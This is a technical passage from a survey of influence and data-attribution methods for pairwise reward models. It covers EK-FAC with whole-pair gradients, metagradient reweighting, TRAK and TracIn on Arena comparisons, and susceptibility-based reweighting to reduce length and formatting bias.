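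K-FAC needs a further assumption to handle these sums. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues distinguish two versions in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023). K-FAC-expand drops all products between different positions. As the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains, this amounts to treating positions as extra examples in the batch. K-FAC-reduce averages the inputs over positions, sums the signals, and treats the results as a single input and signal.

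Eschenhagen and colleagues say the number of loss terms determines which version of K-FAC fits. K-FAC-expand suits a translation model, which has one loss term per token, and K-FAC-reduce suits an image classifier, which has one per image. The Bradley-Terry loss has one term per pair, so by this rule K-FAC-reduce suits it too.

Neither version works well for a pair. Suppose each response has two positions, and each position contributes 1 to the gradient of its response's reward along the same direction of the weights. K-FAC-expand adds up four squares and gets 4, but the true margin gradient is (1 + 1) − (1 + 1) = 0, so the true curvature is zero. If the rejected response's two positions have the opposite sign, the margin gradient is 4 and the true curvature is 16. Grosse and colleagues note that in language modelling, correlated positions can make the true value larger than the independent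 sum by a factor of up to the number of positions. With a pair, the true value can also fall to zero.

K-FAC-reduce fails in the reward head when applied to both responses together. The signals there are +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, so they sum to zero and the head appears to have no curvature. One could apply the method to each response separately and then subtract, but the factorisation would need another approximation because the difference of two outer products is generally not a single outer product.

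Eschenhagen and colleagues saw little difference between the two versions when they used them to train a graph neural network and a vision transformer. This is only mildly reassuring for influence scores. A poor curvature matrix can slow training, but later steps can still correct the weights, whereas no later steps can correct an influence score.

### Two responses are not two examples

The most damaging mistake would be to treat the two responses as separate examples. Suppose that, along one direction, the chosen response's reward gradient is 11 and the rejected one's is 9. The margin gradient is 2, and its square is 4. Squaring the responses separately gives 121 + 81 = 202, about 50 times too much. (Both numbers still have to be multiplied by p(1−p).)

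A constant factor of 50 would not change the ranking, but the error varies between directions. If the two gradients along another direction are 1 and −1, the margin gradient is again 2 and its square is again 4, but the separate squares add up to only 2. The estimated curvatures of the two directions then differ by a factor of 101, although the true curvatures are equal. Inverting these estimates would suppress almost all influence along the first direction and exaggerate it along the second.

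Damping can spread the error further. If a layer had only these two directions, the damping, set to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, would be 10.2 instead of 0.4. It would then exceed the curvature in the second direction, and the inverse there would be 0.08 instead of 0.23. In the first direction, the inverse would be 0.005 instead of 0.23.

The sum of 202 would be reasonable for a dataset in which people judged each response separately as good or bad, because such labels constrain the level of each reward. Comparisons do not constrain that level.

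### What the eigenvalue correction repairs

Grosse and colleagues faced a similar problem with tokens. They fitted C and S as if tokens were independent, but refitted the eigenvalues with the full gradient of each sequence, summed over its tokens. The equivalent for comparisons is to refit the eigenvalues with the full Δ_W of each pair, including the minus sign. In the example above, this gives 4, while refitting with each response's gradient separately gives 202 again.

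The choice can depend on how the data are arranged in a batch. In curvlinops, the eigenvalue correction sums the gradient over all positions in each row of the batch, rotates the result into the eigenbasis, squares it, and then sums over the rows. Reward-model code often puts the chosen and rejected responses in separate rows, in which case the correction would square their gradients separately.

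One remedy is to put the prompt in a row once, followed by both responses, with an attention mask that hides each response from the other and position numbers that restart for the second response. A backward pass from the margin then gives every signal the right sign, including the difference b⁺ − b⁻ at the prompt positions. Another remedy is to intercept the gradients of the two rows and add them before squaring.

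Kronfluence, another library, offers K-FAC and EK-FAC for linear and convolutional layers. One can check any implementation by summing a layer's refitted eigenvalues. The sum should equal the average of p(1−p)‖Δ_W‖² over the pairs, because rotation doesn't change the length of a gradient. If the sum is instead the average of p(1−p)(‖g₊‖² + ‖g₋‖²), where g₊ and g₋ are the two reward gradients in that layer, the software has treated the responses as separate examples.

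Even when this check succeeds, the directions can still be wrong. Take the reward head and the earlier pair with features (3, 1) and (3, 0), ignore the factor p(1−p), and let λ = 0.01. The true margin gradient is (0, 1), and the influence of this pair on its own margin, Δgᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹Δg, is 0.99. Treating the responses separately gives the curvature matrix

(3, 1)(3, 1)ᵀ + (3, 0)(3, 0)ᵀ = [18 3; 3 1]

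and an influence of 1.96. Refitting the eigenvalues on the separate responses changes nothing. Refitting them on the whole pair lowers the influence to 1.73, which is still 75% too high.

The remaining error comes from the eigenbasis, which the shared feature has tilted by about ten degrees. This spreads the single direction (0, 1) over two basis directions. EK-FAC treats these as unrelated, and each contributes almost as much influence as the true direction should. More damping would reduce the error because the smaller component would count for less. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for tokens, where the correction can miss links between directions if the correlations are not aligned with the basis.

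Whole-pair gradients would also give a better basis. It would consist of the eigenvectors of two matrices, the average of p(1−p)Δ_WᵀΔ_W for the input side and the average of p(1−p)Δ_WΔ_Wᵀ for the output side. In the example, this restores the direction (0, 1) and the correct influence of 0.99. The optimizer Shampoo builds its two matrices from gradients in a similar way, and Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, the documentation of a library for influence estimates, lists Shampoo as an alternative to K-FAC and EK-FAC. Whole-pair gradients take more computation to process than separate inputs and signals, but a random subset of the pairs may be enough to find the basis.

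### One output and many layers

All these versions ignore the curvature between layers, which may be a worse assumption for reward models than for language models. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) cites a theoretical result that this curvature becomes negligible relative to the curvature within layers as the number of output classes grows. The proof covers only very simple networks at random initialisation, but it offers some justification for the assumption in language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. It offers less for reward models, which have a single output.

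Treating layers as unconnected can inflate influence scores. Suppose a network has L layers of one weight each, and every pair has a margin gradient of 1 in every layer. Ignoring p(1−p) and the damping, the influence of one pair on another's margin is 1, because the layers are redundant. Treating the layers as unconnected gives 1 for each layer, or L in total. The score of a pair that affects only one layer would not be inflated this way. Scores for a habit that many layers help to produce, such as preferring long answers, could therefore be too large relative to those for rarer and more local patterns.

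Hong and colleagues measured how each approximation affects LDS in small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They started from the exact Hessian, added the approximations one at a time, and computed the LDS of each version, with about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. The table shows each step's share of the total drop in LDS for an eight-layer network.

| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
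|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Layers treated as unconnected | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker eigenbasis with refitted eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Eigenvalues not refitted (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Refitting the eigenvalues helped at every stage. After 1,000 epochs, separating the layers caused the most error, which refitting within a layer can't correct. The eigenbasis also matched the true one less well in deeper networks. These networks were tiny and started from random weights, so the percentages probably won't be the same for a reward model. But the results show that the Kronecker structure isn't always the main source of error.

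The eigenvalue correction doesn't help in every application. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained GPT-2-type language models and tested whether influence scores could find the training sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They used K-FAC without the correction because it didn't clearly improve the results and needed another pass over the data. However, they had compressed the gradients and normalized the scores as in cosine similarity, and their test measured how well the scores found relevant text, not how well they predicted the effects of retraining. There is also a stronger reason to refit the eigenvalues for comparisons, because this is the step that can restore the minus sign between the responses.

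### Validation on language-model losses

The main evidence that EK-FAC works for large models comes from Grosse and colleagues, who applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Retraining such models was too expensive, so they compared the scores with the proximal Bregman response function, the modified question that the damped Gauss-Newton score answers. For a reward model, the function asks which weights θ minimise

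(1/n) Σ KL(p̂ᵢ ‖ pᵢ) + ε ℓₖ + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here p̂ᵢ and pᵢ are the preference probabilities for pair i before and after the change, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions, and the last term penalises changes to its weights.

Grosse and colleagues minimised the corresponding objective for small regression and image models and, approximately, for a language model with 810 million weights. In each case they correlated the estimated influence of 500 training examples with the actual change in a query's loss. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used, and both did better than gradient similarity on every task. For the language model, the training sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by gradient similarity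 had no noticeable connection to it.

EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over ten queries, even including the time to fit its matrices. LiSSA has to run a new series of Hessian-vector products for each query, while EK-FAC needs only a few matrix multiplications once it has been fitted. Most of the remaining work is computing the training gradients. To share that work between queries, Grosse and colleagues compressed each corrected query gradient to a rank-32 approximation, with negligible error, so that hundreds fit in memory during a single pass over the training data. A reward model with one average query would not need this compression.

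They applied the method only to the feed-forward layers and kept the attention weights fixed. On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers, which is another reason not to score a fully trained reward model by its head alone. All their queries concerned pretrained models. Other researchers have since extended EK-FAC to models with all their weights fine-tuned, to trace predictions back to the pretraining data. This could help explain where a reward model's features came from, but it doesn't show which comparisons taught the model to reward them.

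Agreement with the response function is also only a limited success. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, EK-FAC scores correlate only modestly with the ground truth across a range of datasets and networks. To improve them, the paper uses EK-FAC inside an iterative solver. At each step, the solver multiplies its current answer by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, finds the difference between the result and the query gradient, and uses EK-FAC to turn that difference into a correction.

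An iterative solver that scales its steps by EK-FAC's curvature estimates would remove EK-FAC's errors for comparisons too, provided that they aren't too large. If EK-FAC gives a curvature of 202 where the true value is 4, each step removes only 2% of the error. If it gives 2, each step overshoots by as much as the original error, and the solver never converges unless it takes shorter steps. Fitting the eigenvalues on whole pairs would therefore still be useful.

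A test on a reward model wouldn't need to minimise the response function's objective, because for small ε the exact solve from dot products gives the same answer. This solve is feasible for LoRA adapters and a few thousand comparisons. One could correlate its scores with those from EK-FAC fitted in three ways: on separate responses, with eigenvalues from whole pairs, and with both eigenvalues and eigenbasis from whole pairs.

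## Differentiating through training and sampling the posterior

The methods described so far start from the finished reward model, and those that correct for curvature approximate the inverse of a curvature matrix. Two other approaches, metagradients and susceptibilities, need no inverse. Metagradients measure a comparison's effect by differentiating through all later training steps. To estimate susceptibilities, researchers sample weights around their trained values and measure which losses rise and fall together. Both approaches take far more computation than gradient similarity or DataInf, but researchers have used both on reward models at a realistic scale.

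### Following a comparison through training

Each training pair has its own multiplier in the loss, normally 1. A metagradient is the derivative of the query loss with respect to these multipliers, taken through the whole training run.

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η. If the batch at some step contains pair k, a small increase in its multiplier shifts the model's weights along η(1−pₖ)Δgₖ. Each later step multiplies this shift by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch.

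Carrying a separate shift forward for every pair would take too much memory, so the calculation runs backwards. It starts with a vector v equal to ∇Q at the final weights, then goes through the training steps in reverse order and does two things at each:

1. For every pair in the batch, add η(1−pₖ) v·Δgₖ to the pair's score, using pₖ and Δgₖ from that step.
2. Replace v with (I − ηH)v.

One backward pass gives the scores of all the pairs, with the usual sign. If v never changed, these would be TracIn scores with the opposite sign. If H stayed constant and every batch contained the whole training set, they would approach the influence function's scores as training continued. Metagradients do not assume that v or H is constant, or that each batch contains the whole training set.

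Suppose the single-weight model starts at 0 and trains for two steps with η = 1, first on comparison A and then on comparison B, both won by the longer response. A raises the weight by 0.5. This reduces the model's error on B from 0.5 to 0.378, so B raises the weight by 0.378, to 0.878. TracIn assigns A an influence of 0.5. But without A, B would have raised the weight by 0.5, so removing A lowers the final weight by only 0.378. The metagradient for A is 0.382, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.235), where 0.235 is the curvature p(1−p) at the second step.

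This calculation still works with negative curvature because it doesn't require inverting anything, but negative curvature makes v grow. According to *MathaMAGICal*, v can overflow over a full training run because nothing rescales it.

The backward pass also needs the model's weights at every step, which take too much space to store. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. With T training steps, it needs about T log T extra steps and stores about log T states. It also handles Adam by differentiating through the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. In practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. Each query needs its own backward pass, though the average loss over a query set counts as one query. *Data Attribution via Sketched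 Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many queries together.

The scores are very accurate for small changes to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained models without a random 1% of their training examples and computed the LDS. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the prediction is a linear approximation of a nonlinear effect.

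This test suits metagradients well because every retraining run used the same starting weights and order of examples, so the scores describe one particular run. Someone cleaning a dataset for future reward models would want the average effect over many runs, and would need to average metagradients from several seeds. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a multiplier roughly doubles its effect. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps are enough to fix this. The scores then leave out the effect of those steps.

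### Adjusting the multipliers in segments

Driss and colleagues used metagradients to improve reward models. They start with a multiplier of 1 for every pair and adjust the multipliers to lower the loss on a small, trusted target set. A full metagradient for every adjustment would require several training runs each time, so they divide the run into segments, usually ten, and proceed as follows:

1. Train the model for one segment with the current multipliers.
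2. Compute the metagradient of the target loss at the end of that segment, going back only to its beginning.
3. Lower the multipliers of harmful pairs, but not below zero, and raise those of helpful pairs.
4. Continue with the next segment. After the last one, return to the original model and start another pass.

Each pass trains one complete reward model and adjusts every pair's multiplier once, in the segment that contains the pair. As a shortcut, the metagradient includes a pair's effect only up to the end of that segment, so it does not reflect whether later segments would undo most of the effect.

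On 77,000 Arena comparisons, the procedure took 58 GPU-hours to reach a lower loss than any method that used less compute. For large datasets, training a small function to predict the multipliers can reduce the compute needed. Driss and colleagues used a linear function of the text embeddings of the prompt and the two responses, with 4,609 parameters. It worked about as well as fitting a separate multiplier for each pair, and it can assign multipliers to new pairs.

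### TRAK, TracIn and influence on Arena data

The main experiment used the 155,577 Arena comparisons described earlier to train reward models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights. The target set contained 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. The test set contained another 6,796 such comparisons.

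With equal multipliers, the test loss was 0.663. Guessing would give 0.693, so the model had learned very little about this domain from ordinary Arena votes. Adjusting the multipliers reduced the loss to 0.578.

Driss and colleagues compared this with selecting pairs once. They scored every pair with TRAK, TracIn or an approximate influence function, then trained on the best-scoring pairs, keeping between 10% and 99% of the dataset. They repeated the kept pairs to match the size of the full dataset, so that every run had the same number of steps. They used 100 separate comparisons to choose the best of ten checkpoints from each run. The table gives the results for light and heavy selection.

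| Method | Test loss, 90% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Kept pairs won by the shorter response, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
| Approximate influence | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

TRAK's 0.619 was the best result of any selection method. By dropping one pair in ten, it achieved about half as much improvement as the adjusted multipliers. The ranking of the three methods at 90% is weaker evidence, since each figure comes from a single training run.

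When only 10% of the pairs were kept, all three losses were far worse than guessing, so the models were confidently wrong about many pairs. Repetition is unlikely to be the main cause, because the chosen checkpoint could have come from the first tenth of training, when the model had seen each kept pair about once.

A length bias is a better explanation. Driss and colleagues write in their main text that heavy selection skews the kept preferences towards longer responses, but the counts in their appendix show the opposite. The shorter response won 40.3% of the comparisons in the full dataset and twice that share in TracIn's top tenth. A model trained on those pairs would learn to prefer short answers and incur a large loss whenever a longer answer was right.

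The size of the skew fits the formulas. Nothing in TracIn stops a common difference in length from dominating its dot products. TRAK's inverse matrix shrinks such shared directions, and TRAK's selection had the smallest skew. Driss and colleagues caution that their counts describe the selected data and don't prove that length caused the losses.

Their version of TRAK may not be the best one for comparisons. It compressed gradients to 1,024 numbers and built its curvature matrix from "per-example gradients". If these are loss gradients, the matrix is the empirical Fisher, which is biased towards badly fitted pairs, instead of the matrix of margin gradients that TRAK's formula uses. They don't specify the settings behind "approximate influence", so that row is weak evidence about any particular approximation, such as DataInf or EK-FAC.

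### Better estimates or repeated adjustment

The gap between 0.619 and 0.578 has at least two possible causes. Metagradients estimate a pair's effect differently from TRAK, and the segmented procedure adjusts the multipliers repeatedly, each time using a model that reflects the previous adjustments. A one-time selection can't account for these changes in the model. For example, if a thousand pairs all contain the same useful pattern, a one-time selection may keep them all, while repeated adjustment can stop raising their multipliers once the model has learned the pattern.

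The choice of optimizer suggests that repetition matters a lot. SignSGD, which updated the multipliers in this experiment, ignores the size of the metagradient and moves each multiplier up or down by a fixed 0.1. If a pair looks harmful on every pass, its multiplier reaches zero after ten passes, whether its estimated effect is large or tiny. The estimate therefore only needs to have the right sign most of the time, and each pair's effect is estimated several times.

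There is also evidence that the estimates matter. On 30,000 comparisons, Driss and colleagues ran the same repeated adjustment with metagradients through the whole pass and with metagradients through a single training step. The single-step version, which is close to gradient similarity apart from the optimizer, performed worse. They also report that making the segments nearly as short as one step does significant harm in general. Gradient similarity therefore misses something useful even when the adjustment is repeated many times. It is unknown whether TRAK would too, since nobody has recomputed TRAK scores after every pass and used them to adjust the multipliers. The reverse test, selecting pairs once by their metagradients, would be even simpler.

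Repeated adjustment also reuses the target set, and can overfit it. With 3,000 expert-level comparisons as the target, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss and later ones raised it. A target set doesn't need to be large, however. Driss and colleagues tried several budgets of science comparisons, dividing each between the target set and the training data. At every budget, the best split put 250 in the target set and added the rest to the training data.

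The target can be something other than a loss on comparisons. In one experiment, it was how closely a ranking of chatbots by the average reward of their answers matched the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation on held-out chatbots was 0.54 with equal multipliers, 0.57 with multipliers adjusted for the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.63 with multipliers adjusted for the ranking. Some of the gain may come from changing the overall level of each prompt's rewards, which affects these averages but isn't determined by ordinary comparisons.

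### A covariance in place of the inverse

Susceptibilities replace the single trained model with a cloud of similar models. Each set of weights θ near the trained weights θ̂ gets a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

where L is the average training loss and n is the number of pairs. The constant β sets how strongly the training data constrain the weights, and γ sets how strongly the distribution ties them to θ̂. With β = 1, this is an ordinary Bayesian posterior whose prior is centred on the trained model.

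Now give pair k a small extra weight ε in the loss. This multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−nβε ℓₖ(θ)), so models with a high loss on pair k become rarer. If those models also tend to have a high query loss, the average query loss falls. Differentiating the average at ε = 0 gives

d⟨Q⟩/dε = −nβ Cov(Q, ℓₖ)

where ⟨Q⟩ is the average of Q over the cloud and Cov is the covariance over the same cloud. This is an exact identity and contains no gradients or Hessians. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* calls the derivative a Bayesian influence function. A susceptibility is the same quantity without the factor nβ, and with the average training loss subtracted from ℓₖ, because giving one pair a larger share of the data leaves less for the others.

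The classical formula follows if the cloud is Gaussian and small enough for the losses to be linear across it. The covariance matrix of the weights is then (nβH + γI)⁻¹, and the covariance of two linear functions is the product of their gradients with this matrix in between:

−nβ ∇Qᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ = −∇Qᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ, with λ = γ/(nβ)

This is the damped influence score.

The two versions differ when the losses curve noticeably within the cloud, because the linear approximation leaves out that curvature. In the one-weight model where the longer response won 90 of 100 comparisons, the classical scores for a dissenting and a conforming comparison were −9 and +1. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the exact covariances give −9.5 and +1.0.

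### Sampling the cloud

Computing these covariances exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they are estimated from samples. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes small gradient steps on random batches, adds noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards θ̂. The loss on every training pair and every query is recorded at regular intervals. Each score is the sample covariance between the recorded losses of a training pair and those of a query.

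Sampling the posterior requires no per-pair gradients or large matrices, and it works for any layer type. But every draw requires a forward pass over the whole training set, and estimates from a few hundred draws are noisy. With 400 independent draws, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and successive draws from the same run are not independent.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the sampled scores had about the same LDS as EK-FAC for a small image classifier, and a higher one when the dataset was small. For Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the best LDS from a wide search over sampler settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The researchers attribute the low score to the sampler, which is plausible because the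 identity is exact. But even perfect sampling might not match the results of retraining, because retraining produces a single model while the sampled scores average over many.

### Reducing style bias in a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 comparisons from the Skywork dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which has a short version of each response, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. The correct response is more elaborate in style than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, matches it in Normal ones and is less elaborate in Hard ones. The reward model got 87.6% of the Easy comparisons right but only 42.4% of the Hard ones.

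The researchers computed each training pair's susceptibility for the loss on each of the three splits. This gives a matrix χ with three rows and 74,508 columns. They then chose a target d = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses, and set the pairs' multipliers to

1 + α χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹d

The second term is the smallest change in the multipliers, by sum of squares, that moves the three losses in the direction of the target, and α sets the size of the change. The only matrix to invert is three by three, and inverting it corrects for the three losses' tendency to move together. About 5% of the multipliers came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers reversed the label and used the multiplier's absolute value.

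They retrained the model from the start with these multipliers. The table shows the accuracy averaged over five seeds.

| Test | Equal multipliers | New multipliers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

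The new model depends much less on style, since the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17. It did not get better at recognising correct answers. Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. The researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check.

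The multipliers reflect more than length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. When the researchers set multipliers by word count alone, Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4. They didn't tune this rule, though, and a weaker version might have balanced the gain and losses better.

The change was also too large for the linear theory to predict its size. The multipliers had a standard deviation of 0.56, and the requested shifts were as large as the losses. Wang and colleagues therefore use the susceptibilities to guide the direction of the change but choose its size by trial and error.

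### A side effect and the pairs behind it

The worst side effect was lower accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these comparisons, the correct response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training pairs of the same kind, in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. They searched the dataset for refusal phrases and found that in 2,112 pairs, 2.8% of the dataset, the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average multiplier of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and the procedure had reversed the labels of 27% of them. They then reset the multipliers of these pairs to 1 and retrained. The loss of accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3,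 while the gain on Hard comparisons stayed at about 14 points.

This is unusually direct evidence because the explanation was tested by retraining. It supports the explanation for the group as a whole, but not the score of any single pair. The scores alone also weren't enough to find the group, since someone had to guess what the pairs would look like.

Splitting the target by subject was another remedy. With 15 losses instead of three, accuracy on the alarming but harmless Easy requests fell by only 1.7 points, and overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7 points. The gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

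The susceptibilities also revealed a bug in the data processing. In 2,504 pairs, truncation had cut off both responses and left only the prompt, and these pairs all had the same susceptibilities. The margin of such a pair is always zero, so its loss is always 0.69 and has zero covariance with anything. Its susceptibility then depends only on the subtracted average loss, which is the same for every pair. The researchers removed these pairs before the analysis.

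### What the sampling cost, and where the multipliers transfer

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The sampler ran four chains with 100 draws each and 30 steps between draws. Each of the 400 draws required a forward pass over 74,508 pairs, for a total of about 30 million pair evaluations. If a forward and backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass, computing every pair's gradient once would take less than a hundredth of the time needed for those evaluations.

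It isn't clear that the extra computation produced better scores. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 300 and γ to 50,000, which corresponds to damping of λ = 167. In the Gaussian approximation, the scores would then correct for curvature only in directions where it is at least of that order, and would otherwise reduce to gradient similarity. The approximation may not hold, since these settings let each weight vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.0045, and billions of weights vary at once. The covariances could therefore contain information that gradients at the trained weights lack. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their scores with gradient-based ones, although the formula for the multipliers would work just as well with three columns of TRAK or DataInf scores.

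The computation doesn't have to be repeated for every model. Wang and colleagues applied the multipliers from the 9B model to other models without new sampling. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 2.8 (±1.6) for Llama 3.1 8B. Driss and colleagues likewise found that multipliers from their model with half a billion weights improved Qwen2.5 reward models with up to seven billion. Within a model family, one can therefore estimate the effects on a small model and use the resulting multipliers to train a large one. The weak result for Llama suggests that these scores partly measure properties of the model family rather than of the comparisons.

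## How much accuracy the approximations lose

Each approximation in an influence calculation adds its own error, and researchers have measured few of these errors on reward models. The table lists the errors in the order they enter the calculation.

| Source of error | Known tests on a pairwise loss | Known tests on other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Model not at a minimum | None that isolates it | Small image network, correlation of 0.86 with retraining |
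| Dropped second derivatives | None | Digit classifiers |
| Empirical Fisher in place of the Gauss-Newton matrix | None | Training steps, but not influence scores |
| Separate layers and Kronecker factors | None | Digit classifiers |
| Adapter weights only | None | A mismatch reported without a figure |
| Compressed gradients | DataInf scores for sycophancy, correlation of 0.93 | Language models, correlation of 0.97 |
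| Damping | None | None that isolates it |
| Extrapolation to removing or relabelling many pairs | Refitted chatbot rankings, correct in nine of nine datasets | Image and language models |

Hong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of curvature matrices, using small digit classifiers. Each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC generally lowered the LDS. They also measured how well each approximate inverse undid the true Hessian when applied to training gradients. An approximation that adds little error on this measure can still lower the LDS substantially. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the total error but 72% of the drop in LDS, while skipping the eigenvalue correction caused 60% of the error and 18% of the drop.

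Hong and colleagues used no damping, because it would have affected the matrices differently. They discarded eigenvalues with absolute values below 10⁻⁴ and kept the rest, including negative ones. Their results therefore don't show how much damping reduces accuracy.

With adapters, some of the problem can be seen without retraining, because the scores depend on how the product BA is split between B and A, even though the split doesn't change the model's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that changing the split altered the gradients of individual rank components by a median factor of 2.8. One remedy is to rewrite the finished adapters so that BᵀB = AAᵀ before computing gradients. The factors can then differ only by a rotation, which rotates all the gradients together and leaves their dot products and the damped scores unchanged. The scores are then well defined, but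 they may not be closer to the effect of retraining, since the optimizer worked on the original factors.

### From a tiny change to a large one

An influence score is a slope at the current weights, so multiplying it by a change that isn't small can give a wrong prediction. This happens in the one-weight model, where the longer response won 90 of 100 comparisons.

| Change to the training data | Predicted change in the weight | Actual change |
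|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 dissenting pair | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Remove 5 dissenting pairs | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Remove 8 dissenting pairs | +0.80 | +1.61 |
| Relabel 5 dissenting pairs | +0.56 | +0.75 |
| Relabel 10 conforming pairs | −1.11 | −0.81 |
| Relabel 40 conforming pairs | −4.44 | −2.20 |

The prediction uses the curvature at the original weight. Removing dissenting pairs pushes p towards 1, where the curvature is lower and the weight moves more easily. Relabelling conforming pairs pushes p towards 0.5, where the curvature is higher.

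All six predicted changes have the right sign and are in the correct order, from the largest decrease to the largest increase. The predicted sizes are less reliable. Removing 8 dissenting pairs moves the weight twice as far as relabelling 10 conforming pairs, although its predicted effect is smaller. In earlier work that Hong and colleagues cite, predictions for removed groups likewise had high rank correlations with the actual effects but sometimes large absolute errors. Summed scores are therefore safer for ranking groups of comparisons from helpful to harmful than for forecasting how far the loss will fall.

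### Leave-one-out retraining

Removing a comparison and retraining is the most direct way to check its influence score, but the result is noisy. Changing the data order or the initial reward head also changes the result on the query, usually by far more than removing one comparison does. Hong and colleagues cite a study that attributes much of the apparent leave-one-out error to this randomness.

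Suppose a new seed typically shifts a held-out pair's margin by 0.1, and removing one comparison shifts it by 0.001. Measuring the smaller shift to within 50% would take about 80,000 training runs with the comparison and another 80,000 without it. Using the same seed for both runs removes most of the noise, but the result then applies only to that seed.

### The linear datamodeling score

The effects of removing comparisons are easier to detect with the LDS because each retraining run leaves out thousands of comparisons at once, often half the data. If each of 15,000 comparisons has an effect of about 0.001, the total effect of leaving out a random half varies with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is no longer negligible next to seed noise of 0.1.

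In this example, noise would still limit even perfect scores to an LDS of about 0.5 with one training run per subset and 0.88 with the average of ten. Hong and colleagues used 50 runs for each of 100 subsets. LDS figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because 0.4 can be nearly the best possible value in one experiment and a poor one in another.

Errors in individual scores still show up when the scores are summed. If the effects are additive and there is no noise, the summed scores correlate with the summed effects about as well as individual scores correlate with individual effects. Comparisons with large effects dominate this correlation. However, the LDS ignores scale, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

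### Planted labels and pruning

Studies of reward models have mostly relied on tests that take less compute. One is to deliberately mislabel some examples and check whether the influence scores can be used to find them, which requires no retraining after the scores are computed. Kwon and colleagues, who tested DataInf this way, acknowledge that mislabelled examples are a proxy and say that few quantitative measures of influence scores exist.

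A method can detect mislabelled pairs well even if its influence values are wrong, because the AUC depends only on whether mislabelled pairs tend to rank above the others. For example, a method that scored every pair by its error, 1−p, might find many randomly flipped labels, even though it would give the same scores for every query and could never identify a helpful pair.

Accurate scores can also be bad at detecting wrong labels. If ten near-identical pairs have the same wrong label, removing any one of them changes little, so each should get a low score. A correct label that represents a minority taste can harm the prediction on the query more than any one of those wrong labels does. This may partly explain why TracIn found more mislabelled images than influence functions with an exact inverse for the last layer.

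Planted labels also don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on datasets in which half of the examples were deliberately misaligned, such as bad medical advice. They ranked the examples, filtered the data and retrained. Some misaligned examples produced worse behaviour than others, but an AUC based on two categories doesn't measure whether a method ranks the worst ones first.

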